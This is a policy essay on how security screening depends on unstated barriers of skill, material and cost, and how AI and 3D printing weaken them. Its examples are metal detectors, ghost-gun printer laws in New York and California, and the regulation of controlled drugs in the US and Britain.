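# Security Screening That Relies on Physical or Skill Barriers, and What AI Does to Them

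## What a safeguard assumes without checking

Security screening is the inspection of people, goods, orders or requests before they go any further. Airports screen passengers, chemical suppliers screen customers, and licensing boards screen would-be doctors. Most screening systems inspect only one feature, usually one that is easy to measure, and otherwise rely on the unwanted act being hard to do. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes some hard things easier, so it matters which difficulties a system relies on.

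The walk-through metal detector is a familiar example. NIJ's *Walk-Through Metal Detectors for Use in Concealed Weapon and Contraband Detection* (2003), a standard from the research agency of the US Justice Department, covers machines that find metal weapons and metal contraband on a person. The detector checks for metal, but the staff want to know whether the person is carrying a weapon. Checking for metal reveals weapons only as long as they contain it, and nobody at the checkpoint verifies that they do. The metal in guns is an implicit barrier, meaning a difficulty of material, equipment, skill, time or cost that a safeguard relies on but does not check.

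A working detector can still miss a threat it wasn't built to detect. A US appeals court noted in a 2011 ruling, reproduced by FindLaw, that a walk-through metal detector cannot detect a liquid or a powder. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) bought body scanners partly for this reason. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016) that the TSA said the scanners had found many kinds of non-metallic items that the metal detector would have missed. The TSA put the cost of the programme at about $2.1 billion for 2008 to 2017, which gives some idea of what it costs to screen passengers without assuming that threats are metal. In 2024 GAO still listed the metal detector alongside the scanner as a primary way to screen passengers, and US law separately bans guns that a metal detector would miss.

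Security checks leave records, such as alarms and counts of confiscated knives, but implicit barriers leave almost none, because people who gave up or never thought of trying don't appear in any log. Officials can therefore credit a check with years of safety that actually came from an implicit barrier, and they may discover the mistake only after the barrier is gone.

### Kinds of implicit barrier

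The difficulties behind screening regimes fall roughly into six kinds. Real safeguards often rest on several at once.

- A physical signature: the unwanted thing gives itself away. A sniffer dog at a baggage carousel is useful because drugs smell. List-based controls, which cover only items named on a list or close to something named there, depend on a similar kind of resemblance. They work as long as the next harmful thing looks like one that somebody has already listed. A function-based control covers anything with a given effect or purpose, named or not, and so avoids that dependence.
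- Scarce material or equipment. "Do not duplicate" stamped on a door key has some force because few households own a key-cutting machine.
- Explicit knowledge, which people can write down and pass on as text. The instructions for opening a child-resistant medicine bottle are often printed on the cap. They keep out small children partly because small children cannot read.
- Tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice or from working beside others. A car with a manual gearbox is harder to steal for a thief who has never driven one, and a written description of the clutch is not much help.
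- Time and cost. Postage limits how many unwanted letters one sender can afford to post. Email has no such limit, hence spam.
- The presence of a real person. A teacher who marks a take-home essay checks the essay, and takes it on trust that the pupil wrote it.

Much of what follows depends on the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes definitions of both from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so one stranger can pass it to another in a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Some know-how may be unwritten only because nobody took the trouble, and an AI system that answers follow-up questions might convey that part. Other know-how may be impossible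 to put into words. The amount of each in a given craft is an empirical question, and researchers in biology have begun to test it with laboratory trials.

### Explaining, designing, doing digital work, impersonating

AI can act on these barriers in four ways.

The most direct way AI lowers a skill barrier is by explaining. A chatbot can gather scattered material, put it in order for a beginner and say what probably went wrong when a step fails. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, treat this as a real change in the field of biological and chemical weapons. They write that AI systems "can lower existing expertise barriers" by combining and interpreting information already on the internet and tailoring the advice (quoted by ASIS International, a security professionals' association). But according to a summary of the report on Inside Privacy, a law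 firm's blog, substantial uncertainty remains about the effect on real-world risk, because there are still practical barriers to producing such weapons.

Because the information was often online already, the useful measure is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources, such as the internet alone. Researchers call this difference uplift. The cleanest way to measure it is a randomised controlled trial, an experiment that assigns people by chance to groups with and without AI.

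Designing means producing something new to a specification. According to ASIS International, the same international report describes AI systems that design molecules and proteins for legitimate research such as drug discovery. Design affects safeguards based on signatures and lists more than those based on knowledge. If a tool can propose a new item that serves the same purpose as a familiar one but doesn't resemble it, a list of familiar items covers less than it did.

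AI can also carry out digital work itself, which weakens time and cost as barriers. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes FrontierML, a set of 21 long machine-learning tasks. Each AI agent (a program that works through many steps on its own) had a computing environment for 12 hours and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and computing power. Stronger agents reliably got better results when they had more money. These engineering tasks had no bearing on any safeguard, but they show that agents can make purchases, build and check without a person involved at each step. A safeguard that relied on such work being tedious is now weaker.

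Impersonation means producing text, speech or images that pass for those of a particular person, or just of a human. It affects the last kind of barrier. A take-home essay written by AI is a mild case, and a phone call in a faked version of a relative's voice is a more serious one.

AI does not by itself supply materials or physical labor, and in late 2026 the substitutes are still limited. The AI developer Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) found that robots can do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings, and that they compete with human workers on cost for 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. These figures describe ordinary paid work. Someone with a strong reason to avoid human helpers might pay far more, so the 0.3% probably understates what that person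 could use, but the limits on what robots can do would still apply.

Robotic laboratories come closer to giving AI a way to do physical work. They already run experiments around the clock, in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, but judging by the title of *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026), people still have to fix them when they fail. The other option is to pay a person to do the work. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports on RentAHuman, a platform where AI agents can offer people money for tasks the agents cannot perform, and calls its success symbolic for now. A hired person can also refuse the task or tell someone about it. Similarly, an agent can fill in an order form for goods, but a supplier still has to ship them, which makes the supplier a natural checkpoint.

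### Surden's argument about law and difficulty

Legal scholars noticed the dependence on practical difficulty well before the current AI systems. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, starts from the view, due largely to the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, that four things regulate behaviour: law, markets, social norms, and the physical and technical state of the world, which Surden calls structure. All four work by making an act harder or less attractive. Some structural constraints are explicit, meaning that somebody built them for the purpose, such as a fence or an encryption scheme. Others are latent, meaning that they are unplanned by-products of what technology makes difficult at the time. An implicit barrier is roughly a latent constraint that a screening regime relies on.

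One of Surden's examples is the paper court file. Public court records have long contained social security numbers and financial details. To find a given detail, a person had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through perhaps thousands of pages. A determined person could do this, but hardly anyone could do it often or look up many people at once, and that protected the people named in the files about as well as a statute would have. The protection disappeared when searchable court documents appeared on public websites, although no legislature had voted to remove it. Surden compares this to repealing a privacy law, except that a repeal is visible and people would know they had lost something.

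The argument gives two reasons why this keeps catching lawmakers out. First, while something is holding down an unwanted behaviour, officials have little reason to ask what it is. The absence of a law is therefore poor evidence that society chose to leave an interest unprotected, since quite possibly nobody ever had to think about it. Second, laws deter people through the threat of a penalty, but people still break them, whereas a structural constraint stops most people in advance and needs no police. That makes it stronger than a law, but only while the behaviour remains difficult or expensive. In 2007 Surden could cite sequencing somebody's DNA without permission as an act so expensive that society had no need to forbid it, and called the constraint "rather fragile" because it depended on fast-moving technology.

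Copyright lost a similar barrier earlier. Duplicating a book once took enough work to deter most copying, until photocopiers, personal computers and the internet made it easy. Publishers responded with digital rights management, which Surden interprets as a deliberate attempt to restore the difficulty.

Surden suggests that policymakers ask which difficulty the new technology reduces, which unwanted behaviours that difficulty held back, and what else could restrain those behaviours without restricting good uses. Slow searches of paper files hindered historians and honest journalists as well as snoops, so Surden argues against simply recreating the old obstacle. The rule of thumb is to restrain only what is known to be harmful.

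The three questions fit a recent case at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Writing a grant application used to take so long that few scientists could submit dozens. NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had enabled lead researchers to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round, and warned that submitting so many applications rapidly may unfairly strain its review process. It replaced the practical limit with a cap of six applications per lead researcher per calendar year, and also ruled out applications that AI had substantially written. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* shows the cap continuing through deadlines in May 2027. NIH did not say how many researchers had submitted more than 40, and it described the share averaging more than six a year as relatively low. It responded early,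 when the barrier had started to weaken, and nothing in the notice suggests a flood of applications.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) applies this idea to AI in general. It argues that most laws are "premised upon the specific capacities and constraints of humans" and that lawmakers wrote them expecting only partial enforcement. Difficulty can restrain the people who enforce a rule as well as those who break it. In the paper's example, which runs in the opposite direction from Surden's, a self-driving car that obeys every traffic law would refuse to speed in a medical emergency, even though the public and lawmakers tacitly accept speeding in that situation.

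Surden was writing about privacy, where often there was no rule at all. Security screening usually has one, along with staff and a machine, and because everybody can watch the check working, the hidden dependence may be harder to see. A more serious difference is that Surden describes structural constraints as close to on or off. Even the court files did not fit that description, and most security barriers are filters that let some share of people through. Some arithmetic shows what happens when one filter weakens.

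### A chain of barriers in numbers

Take some restricted act, and suppose that 1,000 people try it. All the numbers here are invented. Half of them get the material. Of those, 2% have the necessary knowledge; of those, 5% have the practical skill; and of those, 20% go undetected. The expected number of successes is

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1,

or one success for every ten groups of this size. Now let AI raise the share with the knowledge from 2% to 40% and change nothing else. The answer becomes 2, a twentyfold rise.

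That calculation assumes that people who already had the knowledge are no more skilled than people who have just acquired it from a chatbot. This is unlikely in most crafts, because people tend to learn the theory and the practice in the same places. Suppose instead that half of those who already had the knowledge also have the skill, while the share among newcomers stays at 5%. The table shows both versions at each step of the chain.

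| People remaining after each step | Equal skill, before AI | Equal skill, with AI | Skilled insiders, before AI | Skilled insiders, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Get the material | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Have the knowledge | 10 | 200 | 10 | 200 |
| Have the skill | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 14.5 |
| Go undetected | 0.1 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

In the version with skilled insiders, five of the ten people who already had the knowledge also have the skill, as do 9.5 of the 190 newcomers. One in five of those 14.5 goes undetected, so successes rise by a factor of only 2.9, from 1.0 to 2.9.

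The AI has the same effect on the same barrier in both cases, but successes rise twentyfold in one and less than threefold in the other. The number of extra successes is 1.9 in both, because the newcomers are equally numerous and equally unskilled. The cases differ only in how many insiders were already succeeding. A ratio can therefore look alarming mostly because the starting number was tiny, or reassuring because it was already high. For an act that does grave harm each time, the 1.9 extra successes are probably the better guide.

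The other barriers also limit how much weakening one barrier can increase successes. In the equal-skill version, giving everyone the knowledge would raise expected successes to 5, fifty times the starting figure. Giving everyone the material would only double the starting figure, since half had it already. If nobody could get the material, spreading the knowledge would have no effect on successes. Weakening two barriers together is much worse than weakening either alone. With knowledge at 40% and skill up from 5% to 50%, the expected number of successes is 20, two hundred times the starting figure.

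Detection alone would bring the equal-skill figure back from 2 to 0.1 only if the authorities cut the share of people who go undetected from 20% to 1%. This assumes that the number of attempts stays at 1,000, but people who hear that an act has become easier may be more inclined to try it.

An uplift trial that recruits only beginners measures something close to the newcomers' part of this chain. Estimating risk from its result also requires knowing who already had the skill, how many people can get the material, and how well the checkpoint works. For most real safeguards, those figures are far less certain than the invented ones here.

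## Metal detectors, plastic guns and 3D printers

A walk-through metal detector surrounds a person with a changing magnetic field and measures how much the field shifts. Metal shifts it a lot, while cloth, skin and plastic barely do. Staff choose how big a shift sounds the alarm, and if they set the level too low, belts and keys set it off and hold up the queue. The machine therefore relies on guns containing a fair amount of metal. For a long time nobody had to require that, because steel was the practical material for making guns.

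The Glock 17, an Austrian pistol with a lightweight polymer frame and grip, put this assumption in doubt in the mid-1980s. In January 1986, Jack Anderson and Dale Van Atta reported in their newspaper column that Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was buying "Austrian plastic pistols", and critics feared that terrorists could carry them past airport detectors. They were mostly wrong about the Glock, since its barrel and slide are steel and most of its weight is metal, but no law required gunmakers to use any metal.

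The first proposals in Congress would have banned handguns with less than 8 ounces of steel. The National Rifle Association (NRA) opposed them, and the two sides settled on a lower threshold that every gun then on sale met. The House passed its version 413 to 4, and President Reagan signed the Undetectable Firearms Act in November 1988. Under the Act, a gun must be at least as detectable by a walk-through metal detector as a test object containing 3.7 ounces (105 grams) of steel. Its major components must also produce an accurate image on standard airport imaging equipment. It is a crime to make, import, sell or possess a gun that fails either test.

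Congress had turned an implicit barrier into a rule about gun design before the barrier failed, which is rare. This was easy because it cost gunmakers nothing. But a design rule restrains only people who follow it. In 1988 that included nearly everyone who could make a reliable gun, because making one took a factory or a skilled gunsmith. So the Act also relied on an implicit barrier, the difficulty of making a gun at home.

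Congress set the Act to expire after ten years and has renewed it four times: for five years in 1998, for ten years in 2003 and again in 2013, and in 2024 until March 8, 2031.

### Home-made guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of 3D-printed plastic. The State Department used export law to make the group take the files down within days, but by then people had reportedly downloaded them about 100,000 times. The Undetectable Firearms Act came up for renewal that December. Some members of Congress wanted to broaden it to address home manufacture. The NRA supported renewal but opposed any wider scope, and Congress renewed the Act without broadening it. It was already illegal to make or own a printed gun that a detector would miss, but now anyone with a printer could make one at home,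 where no inspector would check.

Later figures cover a related but different problem, the number of privately made guns that police recovered in crimes and submitted to federal authorities. That number rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to a Justice Department report cited in ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), an Associated Press story. The report did not specify how many of the guns came from 3D printers. Some of the rise may reflect police getting better at recognising and reporting such guns.

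Most homemade guns contain enough metal for a walk-through detector to find them. They worry police because they have no serial numbers and nobody ran a background check on the buyer. A licensed dealer is a checkpoint (a step where something is inspected), and it works only if people need a dealer to get a gun. Home manufacture weakens that checkpoint far more than it weakens the metal detector.

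Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun-control group, reports that New York City police recovered nearly 600 untraceable "ghost guns" in 2022, of which only four were 3D-printed. By 2024, nearly a quarter of the ghost guns they recovered were printed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of that state's printer bill, cites another Everytown figure, a roughly 1,000% rise in recoveries of printed guns between 2020 and 2024. That percentage is hard to interpret without the starting number, which in New York was close to zero. The upward trend still seems clear, and record-keeping alone would not easily explain New York's change from under 1% to nearly 25% in two years.

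Regulators dealt with kits first. Sellers had offered gun-part kits and partly finished frames as if they were not guns, so buyers avoided background checks. In 2022 the federal firearms bureau issued a rule that treated some of these products as firearms, which required sellers to get licences, add serial numbers and run background checks. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Justice Gorsuch's opinion held that the Gun Control Act of 1968 covers at least some kits and unfinished frames. The challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, so the Court left disputes over particular products for later cases.

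The ruling restores a checkpoint when someone sells a gun kit. It does little about guns that people print for themselves, because the only seller involved is the one who sold the printer.

### New York and California turn to the printer

In 2026 both states passed laws requiring 3D printers to have a built-in control that checks each design file before printing and rejects any that would produce a gun or certain gun parts. Earlier state laws had mostly aimed at the people who make guns.

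New York acted first, in its May budget. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) also cover machines that cut an object to shape from a digital file. State agencies must convene a working group of experts, including some in artificial intelligence, within 90 days of the law taking effect. The group then has a year to recommend minimum standards, and the state has nine months after that to issue rules. If the group finds the technology infeasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules until the group reverses that finding.

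Under the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), the sales ban begins one year after the rules. ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026) puts the law's effective date in mid-June 2026, so if every step takes its full time, the ban will start around the middle of 2029. A gun-industry business that breaks the ban faces a civil penalty of $5,000 per product. Buyers with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence can get an unrestricted machine once the attorney general has checked their licences and authorised the sale.

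The version of California's bill that went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in June would have banned the sale of printers without blocking technology starting December 1, 2029, with civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It would also have made disabling the technology in order to make guns a crime. The successive digests in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show that legislators removed the crime and the fixed dates. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amended bill on September 26, as part of a package listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026).

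In the final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces, the sales ban depends on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards. From July 2027 at the latest, California's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has 24 months to issue its own guidance or regulations. The sales ban follows a year later.

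| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | 3D printers |
| Technical standard comes from | A state working group, then state rules | ASTM, then state guidance or rules |
| What stops the mandate | A finding that blocking is infeasible, which the group can later reverse | No ASTM standard by July 1, 2029, after which the state may stop checking |
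| Start of sales ban, if officials use all the time allowed | About mid-2029 | Between mid-2030 and mid-2032, depending on when ASTM publishes |
| Exemptions | Buyers with both state and federal gun licences | Printers used only for making film and other entertainment props, plus any the state adds |

California's version is much easier to stop by doing nothing, because it depends on a published standard. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, an article in the 3D-printing trade press, argues that ASTM will never publish one because reliable detection is impossible, so the law will have no effect. Everytown for Gun Safety's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) describes the standards clause as the first stage of an orderly process, with input from industry and academics before any retail requirement. Stevenson is too sure about ASTM, which could publish a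 modest standard for imperfect software, but the law is still weak because nobody has to publish one.

### The arguments over blocking software

Most of the dispute over feasibility is about how software can detect that a file "looks like a gun part". Both statutes set a test of function, requiring the software to determine whether a file would produce a firearm. In practice the software would probably work largely from a list. New York's law authorises a state library of gun design files, including scans of seized weapons, and the Associated Press describes software that would compare each print job with such a library and reject close matches. A rule about function would then be enforced by comparing files with a list, and it would work only as well as the software measures resemblance.

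The obvious precedent is photocopiers that refuse to copy banknotes, which have a few fixed designs chosen by a government. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, points out that firearms are different because a great many shapes can perform the few simple mechanical functions involved. Stevenson adds that many weapon parts have the same geometry as innocent ones. The Association of 3D Printing supports both states' legislation, but its representative Bill Decker nevertheless told the Associated Press that "it's not going to work" and called it more of a political statement.

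On the other side, an account manager at Physna, which sells shape-matching software, told the same reporter that geometric search is mature and ready for this use. Everytown, which sponsored the California bill, also told legislators that the technology already exists. Neither offered test results, and Physna would benefit from a mandate. A public trial on a mix of gun files and ordinary files would be better evidence than either side's assertions, and both laws allow for one before any ban begins.

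A trial would have to measure false matches as carefully as misses, because nearly all printing is lawful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people submit a million print jobs and 100 of them are for gun parts. Software that caught 95 of those but also flagged 1% of the lawful jobs would wrongly block 9,999, so about 99 of every 100 refusals would be mistakes. Wrongful refusals would fall to the number of correct ones only if the software flagged about one lawful job in 10,000. Decker expects more aggressive software to block more harmless items, and EFF makes the same objection to using AI to interpret shapes.

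According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, the June version of California's bill required the standards to set acceptable rates for both kinds of error and barred them from demanding that the software miss nothing. The enacted law leaves those choices to future guidance. EFF had criticised an earlier softening of the bill's performance standard, saying it dropped the pretence that the mandate would work. That seems a little unfair, because a filter that stops many people can be worth having even if some get through.

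How many people the software would stop depends on who prints guns. The California Rifle & Pistol Association told the committee that technically skilled people would evade the software and that criminals would buy printers in other states. Most of Everytown's examples were adults running illegal gun workshops, but some were teenagers, including one in San Jose arrested with 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers in a bedroom. Blocking software might well stop a teenager with an ordinary consumer printer but barely hinder an experienced trafficker. Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, told ABC7 New York that the law could be "a complete game changer", but neither side has published an estimate of how many makers are beginners.

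Displacement, the shift of an unwanted activity to another route after one closes, would also shorten the time that the bans bring benefits. Both bans apply to sales, and by Decker's count the world already has more than 3 million 3D printers, up from about 30,000 in 2012. Printers without blocking technology will be around for years after any ban starts.

The privacy objection is that software that checks every file could also report on every file. EFF warns that businesses could leak prototypes to printer manufacturers, or to governments and the public through data breaches. The published replies do not really answer this. Everytown says that the California law focuses on future consumer sales and limits disruption to legitimate uses, which does not address privacy. New York's statute requires safeguards for the state's library of gun files but not for users' own designs. The risk will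 depend largely on where the check runs, because a check inside the printer need not send the design anywhere, while a check on a company's server requires uploading it. The June version of California's bill allowed the check to run in the printer's built-in software or in the program that prepares a file for printing, but the final laws leave the choice open. EFF also complains that New York's statute is vague and that the state's working group has no duty to work in public.

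Constitutional challenges are likely as well. Opponents in California say the mandate raises serious Second Amendment concerns. In its analysis, the Judiciary Committee saw little Second Amendment risk, since the bill regulates the sale of machines rather than guns, but it was less sure about free speech. In a 2026 case over New Jersey's ban on distributing gun files, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer code only if the challenger shows that the code expresses something. That ruling helps the states, though the committee still called the legal position on blocking software unclear.

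### How much of this is due to AI

AI has contributed very little to the spread of these guns. Polymer-framed pistols were already on sale in the 1980s, and the Liberator appeared nine years before ChatGPT. In 2021, when hardly anyone outside the AI field had used a chatbot, Los Angeles police recovered 1,921 ghost guns, more than double the previous year's number. The Judiciary Committee's analysis and the Associated Press story both cite the spread of 3D printers and the gun designs available online. Neither mentions a case in which somebody used AI to make a gun. That is weak evidence, since police might not ask about AI or might not report its use, but it is what one would expect, because a downloadable design already contains most of the explicit knowledge. A chatbot therefore has less to add than in a field where the instructions are scattered or missing.

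AI has so far played a larger part on the screeners' side. The TSA sped up its purchases of body scanners, which bounce radio waves off the body, after a passenger tried to detonate a non-metallic bomb on a flight to Detroit in December 2009. At first officers looked at the images themselves. After complaints about privacy, the TSA moved to software that marks the location of anything unusual on a generic outline of a person, and an officer then searches that area. The software also flags harmless items. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security offered $1.5 million in prizes for better detection algorithms.

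Schools and stadiums want screening that is faster than an airport's, and Evolv Technologies sold them walk-through scanners, promising that AI could detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, accused the company of making false or unsupported claims. According to the FTC's complaint, the scanners missed weapons in schools but flagged laptops and water bottles. In one case in October 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner and stabbed another student. When school officials later raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%.

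Like older metal detectors that react to belts and keys, these scanners raise false alarms on harmless objects, but they cost more. Evolv's settlement with the FTC barred the company from making unsupported claims about its scanners' accuracy or use of AI, and gave certain schools the option to cancel their contracts. The case concerned Evolv's advertising and does not prove that AI can never tell a knife from a water bottle, but it is a good reason to ask for independent test results before buying.

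## Lists of controlled drugs and chemicals

Most drug laws name the substances they control. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts them into five lists, called schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, holds drugs such as heroin that have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Congress can add a substance by passing a law. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can also add one, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025), the government must weigh eight factors before a permanent listing, including the pattern of abuse and the risk to public health.

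A list is easy to apply because sellers can look up whether a product is illegal, and a crime laboratory only has to match a seized powder to a name. But if the law consists only of a list, an unlisted drug is legal, however closely its effects resemble those of heroin. Legislators could tolerate that gap as long as inventing an effective new drug took years of work by a rare kind of chemist, a skill barrier on which the schedules implicitly relied.

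### How new drugs outran the lists

The barrier was already weakening by the 1980s. In *Statement of Richard Hartunian* (Hartunian, 2016), a federal prosecutor from New York told the US Senate that before 1986, dealers and chemists slightly altered listed drugs and sold the results while the government worked through its procedures. By the 2010s, many sellers no longer needed an inventor, because chemists in China were producing drugs from formulas that legitimate scientists had discovered. The rarest skill in the chain, inventing new drugs, had become explicit knowledge.

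In 2012 Congress added 26 substances to Schedule I in a single law, and manufacturers moved on to others. One supplier, a chemical engineer from Tianjin, followed the listing decisions of Congress and the DEA and changed his stock in response. A court in Florida sentenced him to 50 months in prison in 2016.

Officials call these products new psychoactive substances. The UN drug office's *World Drug Report 2026* (UNODC, 2026) counts 755 of them on the world market in 2024, including 118 that nobody had identified before. By August 2026, UNODC (2026) had received reports of more than 1,500 since its monitoring began. The EU's drug agency recorded 50 that were new to Europe in 2025 and was monitoring 1,050 in all, according to Drink and Drugs News' *NPS still being detected in Europe at a rate of one a week*. The Home Office (2018), Britain's interior ministry, reported that new substances were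 still arriving even though British law already controlled more than 500.

These figures count what laboratories found and reported, so better testing raises them. Late reports also change them. In September 2025, UNODC (2025) had put the 2024 figures at 688 and 101. It also noted that first-time reports hit a ten-year low in 2022 and then began to rise. The rise roughly coincides with the spread of AI chatbots, but the number had gone up and down before, and detections don't show how the drugs were designed. The lists had clearly fallen behind years earlier, without AI.

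### The Analogue Act and its vague wording

The first American response was the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. It treats an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if the substance is meant for human consumption and passes two tests. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. It must also have a substantially similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. (The wording leaves some doubt about whether prosecutors need both. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the government accepted that they do, and the justices assumed so without deciding.)

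Unlike a list of names, the Act covers drugs that don't exist yet, but prosecutors must prove the similarity again in every trial. Hartunian told the Senate that at least ten federal prosecutors' offices had used DEA experts to prove it for one synthetic drug. After Congress listed that drug, manufacturers switched to another, and at least eleven offices called experts about the new one. Sellers also labelled their packets as plant food or glass cleaner so they could deny knowing that anyone would swallow the contents.

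The Act does produce convictions. In one case around Syracuse, prosecutors charged 22 people over an imported ecstasy substitute and convicted 20. Hartunian still said the "wiggle room" in the law made the trade hard to stop. As a prosecutor, he would benefit from a simpler rule, but defence lawyers complained about the same feature. *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' brief in the Supreme Court case, argued that courts were applying markedly different tests of structural similarity because scientists had not agreed on one.

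Stephen McFadden had supplied "bath salts", a type of stimulant, to a video store in Virginia. In his case, the Supreme Court held that the government must prove that a defendant knew the substance was controlled or knew which substance he was dealing with. It added that this requirement eases concerns about vagueness. A federal appeals court has since rejected the argument that "substantially similar" is too vague (FindLaw), but defendants still made it in the *Galecki Cert. Petition* (2024).

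The knowledge requirement protects people who did not know what they were selling. It does less to prevent inconsistent verdicts, since two juries can hear opposing chemists testify and disagree about the same powder. In *Ending the Creation of “Legal” Synthetic Drugs*, Brisson (2020) proposed replacing the Act with bans on whole chemical classes, partly to take that decision away from juries.

### Britain bans the effect

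The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since May 26, 2016, bans the production and supply, for human consumption, of any substance that can affect the mind, whether or not it resembles a controlled drug. Some substances, such as alcohol and medicines, are exempt. The control is function-based, so a chemist cannot escape it by rearranging a molecule, because any product worth selling to drug users has the banned effect.

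The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compared conditions before and after the Act. Police identified 332 shops that had stopped selling the drugs it covered, and open sale had largely ended. Use among adults fell considerably, mostly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 took the drugs. Courts rejected defendants' arguments that the Act did not cover nitrous oxide or synthetic cannabinoids.

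Other results were worse. Street dealers became the main source, especially of synthetic cannabinoids. Use among children under 16 did not change significantly, and in prisons it stayed widespread or increased. Deaths linked to the drugs fell in England and Wales but rose sharply in Scotland. The government had promised to end the "cat and mouse" game between chemists and legislators, yet new substances kept appearing. The reviewers suggested two reasons. Britain's older drug law, which lists the drugs it controls, carries heavier penalties, so manufacturers still gain by keeping their products off that list. Manufacturers also sell to many countries, so a British ban changes little about which substances are worth inventing.

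The Psychoactive Substances Act closed the shops and probably cut casual use, but it did much less for prisoners and homeless people. The ban applied to the whole country at once, so the reviewers had no comparison group. They did check whether drug use in general had fallen or people had become less willing to admit to it, and neither seemed to explain the drop among adults. Transform's *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), a response from a group that campaigns for drug law reform, called the review an admission of "extensive failure", which is too harsh given these findings.

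### Listing a whole family

Fentanyl is a painkiller 50 to 100 times more potent than morphine. It has medical uses, so it is in Schedule II, but traffickers also sold unlisted chemical relatives. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily put the whole family of chemicals structurally related to fentanyl into Schedule I. Congress extended the order ten times, and the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (HALT Fentanyl Act, 2025) made it permanent in July 2025. The family includes thousands of chemicals, many of which nobody has tested or even made.

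This is still a list-based control, but its entry covers many more substances. Prosecutors no longer need to persuade a jury that two molecules are similar, because the statute defines the relationship.

GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), the main official evaluation, found that law enforcement reports of fentanyl relatives not listed by name fell from 7,058 in 2016–2017 to 787 in 2018–2019. DEA officials credited the class order, along with individual listings and a similar Chinese law, but GAO did not try to determine the cause. According to a footnote, the 787 excludes 5,065 reports of 11 relatives that the DEA had listed by name shortly before the order. If the earlier figure included those 11, as seems likely, the comparable total fell only about 17%, from 7,058 to 5,852.

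Prosecutors also made little use of the order at first, bringing only eight cases by December 2020. This does not prove that the order failed, because a deterrent can work without many prosecutions. But the Congressional Research Service found that most trafficking cases involve fentanyl itself, with 3,639 people sentenced for trafficking fentanyl in the 2024 fiscal year and 348 for trafficking its relatives. Fentanyl was already a controlled drug, so the order can have had little direct effect on the main part of the trade. For the same reason, the continued rise in overdose deaths under the order, which Human Rights Watch (2021) pointed out, is only a weak argument against it.

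China began controlling all fentanyl-related drugs as a class in May 2019. US border officers made 352 seizures of fentanyl and related drugs arriving from China in fiscal year 2018, and 10 in the first ten months of fiscal 2020. Over the same period, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. This looks like displacement, though GAO warned that seizures from China had begun to fall well before the controls took effect.

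The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) reports critics' objections that the act's definition, which is based on chemical structure, covers inactive substances and misses dangerous opioids unrelated to fentanyl. ISSUP's *UNODC Current NPS Threats*, a summary of a UN alert, already names one such family, the nitazenes, as a growing concern and says that synthetic opioids now turn up in every region. A 2019 bill in Congress would have defined the class by how the drugs act on the body, which is closer to the British approach, but it did not pass.

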